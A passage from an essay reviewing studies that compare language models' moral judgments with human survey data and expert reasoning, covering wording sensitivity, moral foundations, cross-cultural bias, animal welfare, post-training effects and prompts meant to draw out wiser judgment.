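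In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) retested the result with 30 of the scenarios. They changed the wording of each one slightly, but in a way that greatly changed its meaning. 374 Americans rated either the original or the reworded versions, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B, and Centaur, a version of that Llama model trained further on about 10 million responses from psychology experiments.

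The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios, but only at 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded ones. Rewording changed people's ratings by 2.20 points on average, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.25 for Centaur.

| Original / reworded scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats / rats | −2.78 / +1.24 | −3.96 / −1.59 |
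| Campaigning to release wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | +2.60 / −1.35 | +3.86 / +3.81 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame / shave him | −2.94 / +0.48 | −3.90 / −3.82 |

The prisoner and beard cases look like failures of reading. A model that misses the word "rightfully" is rating the more familiar sentence, so its answer is weak evidence of its view of the new one. The cats and rats case could be a real moral disagreement. GPT-4o-mini responded to that change by 2.4 points, but it still disapproved of killing rats, while people on average approved.

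Schröder and colleagues conclude that the models generalize from similar wording rather than similar meaning. All four models are weak by the standards of late 2026, and I expect current models would notice most of these changes. The retest is therefore stronger evidence against the 2023 result than evidence about current models.

*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) reports that relabeling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers. Small differences between a model's answers and the public's may therefore come from the format of the question.

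### Which moral concerns models weigh more heavily

Larger differences appear when researchers sort moral questions by the kind of wrong involved. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) uses the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's moral foundations theory, which divides moral intuitions into concerns about care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Kirgis gave 116 short scenarios to 21 models from six companies. A nationally representative sample of US adults had already rated the same scenarios for a 2015 paper. In one scenario a boy chuckles at an amputee on the subway, and in another an employee jokes with competitors about how badly the company did last year.

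The models ranked the kinds of moral violation in roughly the same order as people did. But on average they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious, with the largest gap on loyalty. American liberals also put more weight on care and fairness, while conservatives weigh all the concerns more evenly, so the models' answers were closer to those of liberals than to the national average.

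For almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that better prediction brings a model closer to typical views. However, newer models also had different post-training, and Kirgis makes no claim about which stage of training caused the difference. The gap on loyalty may exist because developers train models to be honest, and loyalty often conflicts with honesty. The comparison also relies on a single set of human ratings from about a decade ago.

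*AI Psychometrics*, from 2024, found the opposite pattern in earlier models, which stressed authority, loyalty and purity more than politically moderate Americans did. It used a different questionnaire, so the models may not have changed as much as the two results suggest. The models did not match the American average in either study.

Models can also agree with people's decisions while weighing the reasons differently. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) used dilemmas about whether to report wrongdoing by someone more or less close to the person deciding. Models' decisions correlated strongly with people's, but the weight models gave to care correlated negatively, on average, with the weight people gave it.

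### The majority's verdict without the minority's

A model's answers can match the majority view on every question and still misrepresent public opinion. If 55% of people think an act is wrong, a model that always answers "wrong" omits the view of the other 45%.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models' judgments of 1,618 moral dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments. The dilemmas came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. To make it harder for models to recall the original threads, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell each story without the forum's typical phrasing. The models then judged each dilemma as many times as people had, at temperature 1.

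For the GPT models, the share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the human share by 25 percentage points on average. The difference was small where people nearly all agreed, but rose to about 34 points on the most divisive dilemmas. A model that always gave the same verdict on an evenly split dilemma would be off by 50 points. With about 32 judgments per dilemma, a model that matched the human split perfectly would still be off by about 10 points through chance. On the most divisive dilemmas, the GPT models were therefore closer to giving a single verdict than to reproducing the human disagreement.

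The models' reasons were also narrower than people's. The ten values that models mentioned most made up 81.6% of their mentions, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Nine values appeared on both lists, so the models mostly gave popular reasons, but gave them far more often than people did. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

Lowering the temperature would produce this kind of narrowing, but these models were sampled at temperature 1, so the cause must lie in the models or the prompts. Giving the models values that people commonly raise about a topic improved their match with human judgments by 64.3%, which suggests that they could represent more views than they gave by default. Commenters on one Reddit forum are not the general public, but people like them write a lot of training text.

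### Whose average?

Most of these comparisons use American respondents. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, 2026) covers 48 countries. Zewail and colleagues asked several GPT models to estimate how the average person in each country would answer a questionnaire about six moral concerns, and compared the estimates with answers from 90,802 people.

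Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* that the models overestimated how much people cared about these concerns in Western countries such as the United States and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa. They persisted when the researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries and questioned the models in the local languages. Llama and Gemini models were given similar tests.

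These mistakes suggest that the models learned much less about some populations than others. They don't directly show how the models themselves would answer, because they are mistakes about other people's values. Mohammad Atari, a member of the team, said that estimates may be more accurate for countries with greater press freedom. That would make sense if people who can't publish freely leave less text to learn from. The human sample is also biased, since people who answer online surveys may be more educated and more globally connected than other people in their countries.

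Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found a similar tilt in a model's own moral evaluations. They questioned one multilingual model in several languages and compared its answers with two international values surveys. The answers changed with the language but did not reproduce the differences between countries, and they agreed best with people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) tested 20 models against survey data and reports an average correlation of 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the rest, so by this measure the models are closer to the average Westerner than to the average human.

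### Animals as a test case

The treatment of animals is a useful test because most people accept practices that many philosophers consider seriously wrong. People slaughter more than 70 billion farmed animals a year, not counting fish. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1975 that discrimination based on species, or speciesism, resembles racism. Others disagree, including Carl Cohen, who defended giving humans priority over other animals. If Singer is right, most people today overlook a serious wrong, and we should expect a model with average views to overlook it too.

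Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, gave 17 models 1,003 first-person remarks, such as praise for a soft new pigskin jacket. The models classified 86% of the remarks as speciesist but only 34% as morally wrong. They classified remarks about fur as wrong 49% of the time and remarks about meat 28% of the time. More capable models were no more likely to classify the remarks as wrong.

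Nobody put the same remarks to people, so 34% could be above or below the public's figure. But the differences between practices follow Western custom, in which fur is controversial and meat is normal. In another test, four models continued sentences about killing, processing or eating animals. They went along with the sentence 59.4% of the time on average when it was about pigs, cows or chickens, but objected 95% of the time when it was about cats, dogs or dolphins. Such a sharp line between pigs and dogs is hard to justify by what the animals can feel.

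Three further tests allowed direct comparison with Americans, and the seven models in them differed from people in both directions:

| Test | People | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with speciesist principles, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 on average | 1.8 to 3.3 |
| Saving one human or up to 100 dogs or pigs | Adults favored humans, young children much less so | Nearly always saved the human |
| Saving a human or a chimpanzee of equal mental capacity | Favored the human | No preference |

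When the chimpanzee had the greater mental capacity, five of the seven models chose to save it. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models base their choices on mental capacity rather than species. That would explain the answers about the chimpanzee and the sinking dogs, but not those about pigs and dogs in the sentences about killing. The training text probably also included the questionnaires and discussion of what they measure, so the models may have recognized which answers counted as speciesist. As with talkie's remarks about equality, the principle a model endorses is a poor guide to how it judges a particular case.

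A model's actions can also differ from its stated views. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten models booked outings for enthusiastic travelers who never mentioned animal welfare. Each of the 13 scenarios offered a choice of activities, some of which exploited animals. Picking at random would have avoided exploitation 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided it 64.7% of the time, GPT-5.5 avoided it only 19% of the time, and the other eight models fell in between or matched GPT-5.5.

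These low scores don't show that the models give less weight to animal welfare than people do. The researchers deliberately made the harmful activity the best match for the traveler's request, so a model that chose only by how well each activity matched the request would score below chance. They also had no figures for human travel agents, who might well make the same choices.

The differences between scenarios are more informative. On average, the models avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but avoided a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. They tended to avoid an activity more often when a larger share of the searches, news and encyclopedia text about it concerned animal welfare (a rank correlation of 0.58). The total amount of welfare discussion was a weaker predictor (0.30, which could easily be chance). Under the author mixture, we would expect the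 share to matter more than the total, because the mixture's weights depend on the proportion of writers who raise an objection. With only 13 scenarios and no access to the training text, the evidence is suggestive at best.

### How much comes from post-training?

Comparing a base model with the assistant built from it helps separate the effects of the training text from those of post-training.

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, did this for three pairs of models, using 59 questions about economic issues from a survey of Americans. First they had each model answer many times as a survey participant. Then they asked it to state what percentage of people would choose each answer. They repeated both tasks for the whole public and for six groups, such as Republicans and Protestants. The table shows the average share of answers that would have to change to match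 the survey:

| Model pair | Sampled answers: base / post-trained | Stated percentages: base / post-trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 14B | 26.3% / 45.8% | 23.6% / 21.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.8% / 37.2% | 27.8% / 28.5% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 27.4% / 42.7% | 22.3% / 18.5% |

The base models' sampled answers were much closer to the public's. They were still not very close, since giving every answer an equal share would have produced an error of 27.1%. On a second measure, which gives credit for near misses, the base models clearly beat equal shares. The post-trained models were generally better at stating the percentages, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an error of 14.2%. So an assistant can report that the public is divided and still keep giving much the same answer. It is unknown whether this holds for moral questions. It is also unknown whether it holds for the largest models, because companies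 don't release the base versions of their best models.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, found that four assistants recommended doing nothing in moral dilemmas more often than Americans did. Most of the models also leaned toward answering "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their advice. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the chat version of Llama 3.1 showed both biases strongly, while the version with only pretraining showed neither. Post-training seems to have moved this model away from the public's views.

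However, post-training alters moral distinctions that a base model already makes. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activity of seven base models and their post-trained versions. All the base models already distinguished care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Post-training sharpened the representation of care in Llama 3.1 8B and of sanctity in Mistral 7B, but blurred all five in Qwen2.5 7B. The effect evidently depends on the developer's methods, which fits Kirgis's finding that models from the same company tend to give similar moral ratings.

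A simple calculation shows how post-training can turn a slight preference among raters into a nearly uniform answer. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard formula for the best result of training on a reward while staying close to the base model:

new probability ∝ base probability × exp(β × reward)

Here β sets how strongly training pushes the model toward higher reward. Suppose a base model expresses two opposing views equally often, and 55% of raters prefer the first. In the usual model of ratings, the first view's reward is then higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.2. The trained model gives the first view 55% of the time when β is 1, 88% when β is 10, and 98% when β is 20.

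This is the same arithmetic as lowering the temperature, except that it exaggerates the majority view among raters instead of the majority view among the people who wrote the training text. If only 40% of the base model's answers expressed the view that 55% of raters preferred, training with β at 10 would raise that share to 83%. An assistant's default could therefore be a view that most raters preferred but only a minority of those writers held.

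Dierking and colleagues also trained three models toward one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism. When the training used example answers, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, even on topics absent from the training. With more training, they became worse at answering from the other side when told to, mostly because they could no longer identify which answer belonged to it. Training them only to identify which answer belonged to each side restored much of this ability without greatly changing their default answers.

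Those experiments were one-sided by design, whereas developers normally train for many goals at once. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found much milder effects in ordinary post-trained models. Their arguments for a given value were usually about as varied as before post-training, or slightly less so. A model may therefore favor fewer values but still give varied arguments for each.

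Both of the studies above tested only post-trained models, so they can't show whether base models and assistants differ in their attitudes to animals. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) found that when a model had already been trained to have compassion for animals, further training on general helpfulness weakened that compassion more than further training on code did. Assistants' acceptance of meat eating could therefore come partly from post-training, even if no rater ever judged an answer about animals.

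## Do models reason about moral questions better than most people?

We need a standard for judging whether models reason about moral questions better than most people. Researchers have used the approval of ordinary readers, lists of points that philosophers think a good answer should cover, and consistency across similar cases. For historical questions that are now settled, they could also use agreement with the views that later won acceptance.

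### Four yardsticks and an old dilemma

Suppose a Virginia farmer in 1845 finds a woman who has escaped slavery hiding in his barn and asks his newspaper whether to turn her in. The paper replies that the law requires it, but that he should feed her first and ask her owner to be merciful.

Most of the paper's readers would probably approve of this advice and think it kind. They would have rated it lower if it had told the farmer to help her reach Pennsylvania. Readers' approval can show that advice is clear, tactful and free of mistakes they would notice. But when readers share a blind spot, they favor the worse answer.

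A panel of Virginia clergymen and professors might do a little better. Their list of points to cover could include the law, the owner's loss, the danger to the farmer's family and the duty of charity. With that list, they would notice if an adviser forgot about the family, but they wouldn't notice if an adviser ignored the woman's right to her own freedom unless someone on the panel had thought of that right.

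We can test whether moral advice is consistent without knowing the right answer. Into the early nineteenth century, North African states enslaved captured American sailors, and Americans called this an outrage. An adviser who would tell a farmer in Algiers to hide an escaped American sailor has to explain why a Virginian should hand over a woman who has escaped slavery. Comparing cases like these can expose a society's blind spot by using only beliefs it already holds. But the adviser can restore consistency by claiming that race makes the difference, and people are unlikely to make the comparison unless they already suspect that something is wrong.

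The advice is clearly wrong by the standards of later views. But this test can't settle today's disputes, because later views on them don't exist yet, and compulsory sterilization shows that later views aren't always better.

What "better" means also depends on what moral claims are. Moral realists hold that moral questions have answers that don't depend on what anyone thinks. For them, better reasoning reaches those answers more often, and all four yardsticks are only indirect evidence of that. Moral anti-realists deny that such answers exist, but many still regard some moral reasoning as better because it is more consistent, better informed, or closer to what people would endorse if they thought for longer. On that view, consistency is part of what "better" means, and the Virginia readers' approval matters little because it is a quick reaction. Later acceptance matters only if people changed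 their minds by learning and thinking, rather than because their side lost a war.

Most evaluations of models avoid this dispute by comparing answers with a reference standard, such as the judgments of crowdworkers or experts. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 evaluations and found that 52 did this, while 28 tested consistency. They argue that outside extreme cases no such standard can be the truth, because reasonable people disagree. They would rather test whether a model is reasonable, meaning that its verdicts fall within an acceptable range, it gives adequate reasons, it treats similar cases alike, and its mistakes are understandable. A realist could accept this proposal, since it concerns what evaluators can know. But the acceptable range can reflect the blind spots of the people who set it. Most white Virginians in 1845 would have set a range that excluded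 helping the woman escape.

### What readers approve of

Models seem to do better than most people when ordinary readers judge their moral reasoning, and they have for some time. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations without knowing who wrote them. The adults rated GPT-4's evaluations higher than those written by university undergraduates.

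Dillion and colleagues tested language models' moral explanations and advice in two studies published in 2025. In the first, 501 American adults rated GPT-3.5's explanations as slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than other people's, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. The second used 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The study's 900 participants rated GPT-4o's advice above Appiah's on nearly every measure, including moral correctness, though the difference in nuance was not significant.

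A similar comparison found almost no gap. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out that some of the columns in the GPT-4o study may have been in that model's training data. They used 20 dilemmas that the Times published after GPT-4's release, and gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example of style. Their 187 participants included business students and a small panel of academics and clergy. On a seven-point scale of usefulness, participants rated GPT-4's advice 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, a difference of 0.08 standard deviations that could easily be chance. When they had to choose between the two answers, participants chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them to support a firm conclusion.

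Whether matching a professional ethicist is a much higher standard than beating most people depends on what the raters were responding to. GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which may explain part of its advantage. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply to the 2024 study, argues that writing style accounts for that study's high ratings. In a follow-up with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues found that knowing the source also mattered. Participants favored GPT-4's advice in 53.7% of choices when they didn't know who had written it, but in only 46.8% when they did.

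The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised a more basic objection in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*. He argued that it would be wrong to treat the crowd's judgment as more reliable than Appiah's, because a crowdworker who reads quickly may have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah reached after long thought.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) gives Marcus some support. The researchers asked lay people, professional philosophers and six models to analyze short moral scenarios, then had nearly 1,200 other people compare the answers in pairs. For each scenario they used the best of several lay answers, so the models were compared with better answers than a typical person would give. On standard scenarios from earlier research, no model did worse than the lay answers on any of five measures. GPT-4o's lists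 of morally relevant features did best, and the researchers estimated they would beat the lay lists about 58% of the time.

But in a second experiment, the raters did not prefer philosophers' answers to lay people's either. Perhaps philosophers handle everyday dilemmas no better than a thoughtful layperson, or perhaps they handle them better and ordinary readers can't tell. If readers can't tell, their approval is a poor measure of any reasoning better than their own.

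### What philosophers look for

Grading answers against a list of criteria makes it harder for a model to win on style. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 people trained in moral philosophy, about two-thirds of whom had doctorates. For each of 1,000 dilemmas, one of them wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning, and another reviewed the list. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically harmful to include) to +3 (critically important to include). Some dilemmas are domestic, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked as a kindness. In others, an AI system must decide what to do, such as whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

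The language model GPT-OSS-120B checked whether other models' reasoning met each criterion. The 14 models satisfied an average of 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, 52.7% of those about identifying relevant considerations, and 47.9% of those about weighing the considerations against each other. Larger models often did worse than smaller ones from the same company, possibly because they write out fewer of their reasoning steps.

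Hardly anyone would cover a list of 20 or more points without seeing it, so these scores are less poor than they look. For 30 of the dilemmas, Chiu and colleagues had experts write what they considered high-quality reasoning, in about 500 words. The experts' reasoning averaged 0.53 in one group and 0.55 in another, out of a possible 1. Nobody gave the task to ordinary people, so the benchmark doesn't show whether models do better than most people.

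Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the comparison was unfair because the philosophers wrote lists of criteria while the models wrote essays. They had models write lists for the benchmark's 500 public dilemmas. In a sample of 100, lists by three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' criteria, compared with 68% to 72% for the same models' essays. This test may be too easy, since Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81%.

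To find out what each side had missed, Zhu and Lazar first converted each criterion into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and counted it as unmatched if its similarity to everything on the other side's list was below 0.70. Separately, they had GPT-5.4 identify the criteria that appeared on only one list. A criterion counted as missed only if both methods agreed. They did this for the 100 dilemmas in which the first method had found the most criteria unique to the philosophers, a selection that favored the humans.

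Even so, the 11 models' lists contained 5,748 unmatched considerations and the philosophers' lists contained 2,542, a ratio of 2.26. Each model averaged about five per dilemma, compared with about two for the philosopher. The ratio ranged from 1.63 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 4.44 for GPT-5.4, which was also the judge and may have been better at recognizing its own points as distinct.

Most of the difference came from advice about how to think rather than from facts about the dilemma:

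| Main kinds of unmatched consideration | Philosophers | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consequences, harm or benefit | 917 | 878 |
| Duties, rights or autonomy | 237 | 397 |
| Obligations of a role | 176 | 173 |
| Practical wisdom or framing | 542 | 2,559 |
| Uncertainty and limits of perspective | 285 | 829 |

Requests for balanced framing, practical steps, or a clear link between the reasons and the conclusion were much more common from the models than from the philosophers. In the first three rows, which cover what is at stake in the case itself, the models had 1,448 unmatched considerations, only 9% more than the philosophers' 1,330. Within those rows, effects on careers and institutions came up more often in the philosophers' unmatched considerations, while deception or manipulation came up 185 times in the models' and 23 times in the philosophers'.

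Zhu and Lazar also had GPT-5.4 rewrite the 44% of the philosophers' criteria that it classified as too specific, and the models' average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3. They argue that the rewriting was justified because the benchmark's instructions called for general criteria. But more general criteria are easier to satisfy, so the higher score is weak evidence of better reasoning.

The results make it plausible that current models can list more considerations than most people would, since the models keep up with trained philosophers on the same task. The results are weaker evidence about blind spots, because each unmatched consideration gets the same credit however important it is. In the Virginia case, an adviser who alone mentioned the woman's right to her freedom would get the same credit as one who alone suggested that the farmer sleep on it.

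### Whether the reasons fit the choices

A long list of good considerations is of little use if they don't affect the decision. None of the evaluations that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed tested whether models actually based their verdicts on the justifications they stated.

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for mismatches using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral reasoning. The scale runs from avoiding punishment (stage 1) through following society's rules (stage 4) to abstract principles such as universal rights (stages 5 and 6). Thirteen models responded to six well-known dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. Other language models classified more than 600 of the responses. About 86% were at stage 5 or 6, compared with about 20% for people. By this measure, even the smallest model reasons at a higher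 level than most adults.

Kasat and colleagues doubt that the measure means much. Most of the models gave reasons that fit their choices fairly well, but some, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, regularly gave stage 5 or 6 justifications for choices the researchers considered more typical of stage 3 or 4. The researchers suggest that post-training taught the models the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself, which they call "moral ventriloquism".

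The idea is plausible, but this evidence for it is weak. In Kohlberg's theory, a person's stage depends on their reasons rather than their choice, so someone at any stage can decide for or against stealing the drug. That makes it hard to say what a "stage 3 choice" is. The researchers also find it suspicious that each model stayed at nearly the same stage in all six dilemmas, whereas people vary. But someone who reasoned from principle every time would show the same pattern. The researchers also did not measure how often people's choices fail to fit their own reasons. The study does show that models can easily produce impressive moral language, so evaluators shouldn't take it as proof of good judgment.

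Changing something that obviously doesn't matter is a cleaner test of consistency. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) reports that when only the language of the story changed, between English and Chinese, nine models reversed their verdicts on between 12% (DeepSeek) and 28% (Ernie) of everyday dilemmas. A dilemma has the same answer in both languages, so a model that reversed its verdict must have been wrong in at least one of them.

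People are inconsistent too. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* found that an early ChatGPT contradicted itself, but it also notes that irrelevant differences in wording can lead people to contradictory judgments. We would need bilingual people's verdicts on the same stories to know whether a reversal rate of 12% is better or worse than theirs.

Revealing a moral blind spot takes a pair of cases whose difference matters to most people but perhaps shouldn't, such as the sailor in Algiers and the woman in the barn. Changing a question's language or wording is unlikely to reveal one, because everyone already agrees that neither should affect the answer. The sentences about killing pigs and dogs did test for a blind spot, and the models distinguished between the two animals as Western custom does.

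### Noticing what nobody has pointed out

People with a moral blind spot usually fail to notice a wrong, rather than considering it and deciding it is acceptable. Almost none of the evaluations surveyed by Snoswell and colleagues test whether a model would notice a moral problem, because someone has already turned the situation into a short story about one. The survey describes this as doing 99% of the work for the model.

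Models can detect many moral concerns in a text when told which ones to look for. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, had three models label more than 100,000 tweets, Reddit comments and news extracts according to whether they expressed concern with care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity. Nearly 700 people had already labeled the same texts, and often disagreed. The researchers used a statistical model, rather than a majority vote, to estimate the right labels and each annotator's reliability together, giving more weight to the more reliable annotators. The language models typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators. They missed 19.4% of the moral concerns on average, compared with 52.7% for people, but raised more false alarms (16.1% compared with 10.1%).

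The models did less well on the more basic task of telling whether a text expressed any moral concern. They ranked near the middle of the annotators for tweets, and two of the three did worse than most of the annotators for Reddit comments, although only six people had labeled those. The task also doesn't test judgments of right and wrong, since a reader could correctly label every appeal to loyalty and authority in a sermon defending slavery and still agree with the sermon.

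Models have more trouble finding moral content that a text only implies. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025) tested whether models could detect passages that use moral values to support a demand. Of 51 demands that models failed to recognize, 43 were implicit.

The second experiment in *Discerning What Matters* tested more directly whether models can identify the morally relevant features of a situation. The researchers wrote 12 new scenarios, removed morally loaded words and buried the relevant features among irrelevant details. This time, three of the six models did worse than the lay answers, and the other three did about as well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with an estimated 41% chance of beating the lay answer. All six models are now old, and the lay answers were again the best of several, so the result doesn't show that models are worse at this than a typical person.

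Some of the same researchers have since reached a more optimistic conclusion about newer models. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short scenarios. They then added distractions, such as an unrelated emotional story, irrelevant details or an old chat about something else, and asked again. To compare the lists without a human or a model as judge, they measured how similar in meaning the two lists were, on a scale where 1 means identical. The averages were between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from two unrelated scenarios, so the models were finding much the same features despite the distractions. A far smaller model, included as a check, scored close to the level for unrelated scenarios.

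Distractions may still affect moral judgment. Zhu and Lazar cite an experiment in which unrelated emotional stories shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, and the stories in the new test come from that experiment. A model might list the same considerations each time but weigh them differently.

Stability also can't reveal a blind spot, because a model that always overlooks a certain wrong will do so with or without distractions. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues acknowledge that a model giving the same generic list every time would get a perfect score. The choice of scenarios makes this problem worse. GPT-5.4 wrote them around moral themes, and the researchers used a dictionary of moral words to select those with the strongest moral vocabulary. But people seldom use moral words to describe a wrong they don't recognize. For example, a clerk who listed enslaved people with the mules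 and plows in a plantation's account book would have seen only prices to record, not a wrong to describe.

A better test would give a model the account book, ask it only to check the arithmetic, and see whether it raises a moral concern. The travel-booking test came closer to this than any of the tests above, because the model had to bring up animal welfare itself. Models did poorly on it, which is a reason to doubt that models that can list moral features on request will also notice them unasked.

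### Can models name taboos worth questioning?

Another approach is to ask a model where its own society might be wrong. The taboo prompt that would suit a vintage model has had one small trial, on chatbots from the GPT-4o period. It describes Casimir Liszinski, a Polish nobleman executed in 1689 for denying that God exists, then asks which of today's taboos might deserve similar questioning. Religious taboos are now weak in most Western countries, so the example gives little hint of what to answer. The prompt asks about taboos on speech rather than actions, and excludes opinions that any large group holds.

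The test's author ran the prompt ten times on each of five models, three from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, and scored every answer as a genuine taboo, a false positive or a repeat. One rule of thumb was whether the author would feel comfortable posting the forbidden opinion on Twitter. The models named genuine taboos much of the time. GPT-4o did clearly worse than the others, and models trained to reason at length seemed to make fewer mistakes. One wrong answer was that it is taboo to call death bad in itself, which many philosophers and religions openly do. In an earlier version of the test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet claimed it was taboo to say that a person can have a deeper relationship with another person than with a dog.

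Ten runs, scored by one person, are too few to rank the models. The author suspected that some models would do better than the average person on this prompt, but didn't test it on any people.

A reader objected that all the published examples were familiar, because small communities already debate them openly. The author had left out the answers most likely to start an argument, so the published ones may have been tamer than the rest. The models could also have memorized the published answers, since lists of dangerous ideas have circulated for years, including one that the psychologist Steven Pinker compiled in 2006. The author replied that even a memorized answer has some value, because developers train models to be harmless by current standards, which could have made them unwilling to give it.

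The objection matters more for some purposes than for others. A model that repeats a heresy known to one person in ten thousand has gone beyond the typical author, although only because someone asked for heresies. Repeating it does not show that the model can find a wrong that nobody has written about. Naming a taboo also does not show whether it deserves questioning, since some taboos protect people from old and discredited ideas.

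Taboos may also fail to reveal the deepest blind spots. Another reader asked whether it would really have been taboo in ancient Greece to say that women should have the same political rights as men, or whether people would just have laughed. Around 391 BC, Aristophanes staged a comedy in Athens in which women take over the government.

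## Can a prompt draw out better than typical moral judgment?

If a model represents better moral reasoning than it shows by default, a user could ask for it. In the March 2023 interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever suggested asking a smart enough network what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. He said that "maybe such a person doesn't exist," but that the network would have a good chance of working out how that person would behave. When Patel asked where the insight would come from, Sutskever said it would come from the data of regular people.

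This prompt is a fairer test of the cap claim than "Fellow abolitionists", because it describes a kind of judge without naming a conclusion. It could work by getting the model to imitate real authors who fit the description, or to extrapolate to someone better than any of them.

### Selecting a wise author or extrapolating to one

Selection requires only that the model has learned a mixture of authors. Some people who wrote the training text judge moral questions unusually well. If their writing carries recognizable signs, such as a preface that praises their wisdom, a prompt with the same signs raises their weight in the mixture by Bayes' rule. The model then repeats what its best authors wrote, which would be enough to refute the claim that it can only give typical views.

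Sutskever had something more ambitious in mind, an "imaginary person with far greater mental ability than the rest of us". He thought a model could guess the behavior of someone with a combination of characteristics that no real person has. Suppose 10% of all authors oppose a practice, but 25% oppose it in each of three groups: those who have seen it up close, those with no money at stake, and those who have talked to the people it harms. The odds of opposing it are then three times as high in each group as among all authors. No author belongs to more than one group. A model that learned to triple the odds for each trait would predict a 75% chance that someone with all three traits opposes the practice.

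The training loss doesn't determine whether a model would do this. Training scores predictions only on existing text, and nobody in this collection has all three traits, so the author mixture contains no matching author to weight more heavily. Of two networks with the same loss, one could multiply the odds while the other stays at 25%. Sutskever expected extrapolation to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

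I also picked traits that plausibly improve judgment. The phrase "great insight and wisdom" mentions none of them, so a model has to fill in the traits from how people use those words.

### The popular image of a sage

The main objection is that a model given the wise-person prompt can only predict what people think a wiser being would say. No superhumanly wise person wrote any of the training text, but ordinary people wrote a great deal about what sages, saints and superintelligent machines would say.

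Benjamin Lay shows how different a person with moral insight can be from the popular image of one. Lay was a Quaker who lived in a cave near Philadelphia and campaigned against slavery when many Quakers owned slaves. In 1738 he brought a hollow book filled with red juice to the Quakers' yearly meeting, ran a sword through it and spattered the people around him. The Quakers disowned him, but twenty years later they began to discipline members who bought and sold slaves.

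Suppose that 20 of 1,000 colonial writers condemned slavery. Their contemporaries called 100 of the 1,000 wise, and one of those condemned slavery. They called another 50 mad, and ten of those condemned it. A model trained on these writers would condemn slavery 2% of the time by default, 1% of the time when prompted to answer as a wise person, and 20% of the time when prompted to answer as a madman. But nobody in 1738 had any reason to ask for a madman's opinion, and most of what the other 40 madmen believed was presumably false.

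A current model was also trained on later writers who praise Lay, so the wisdom it simulates includes some hindsight. That hindsight should make the wise-person prompt look effective on slavery, but it doesn't help with a practice whose critics still look like cranks.

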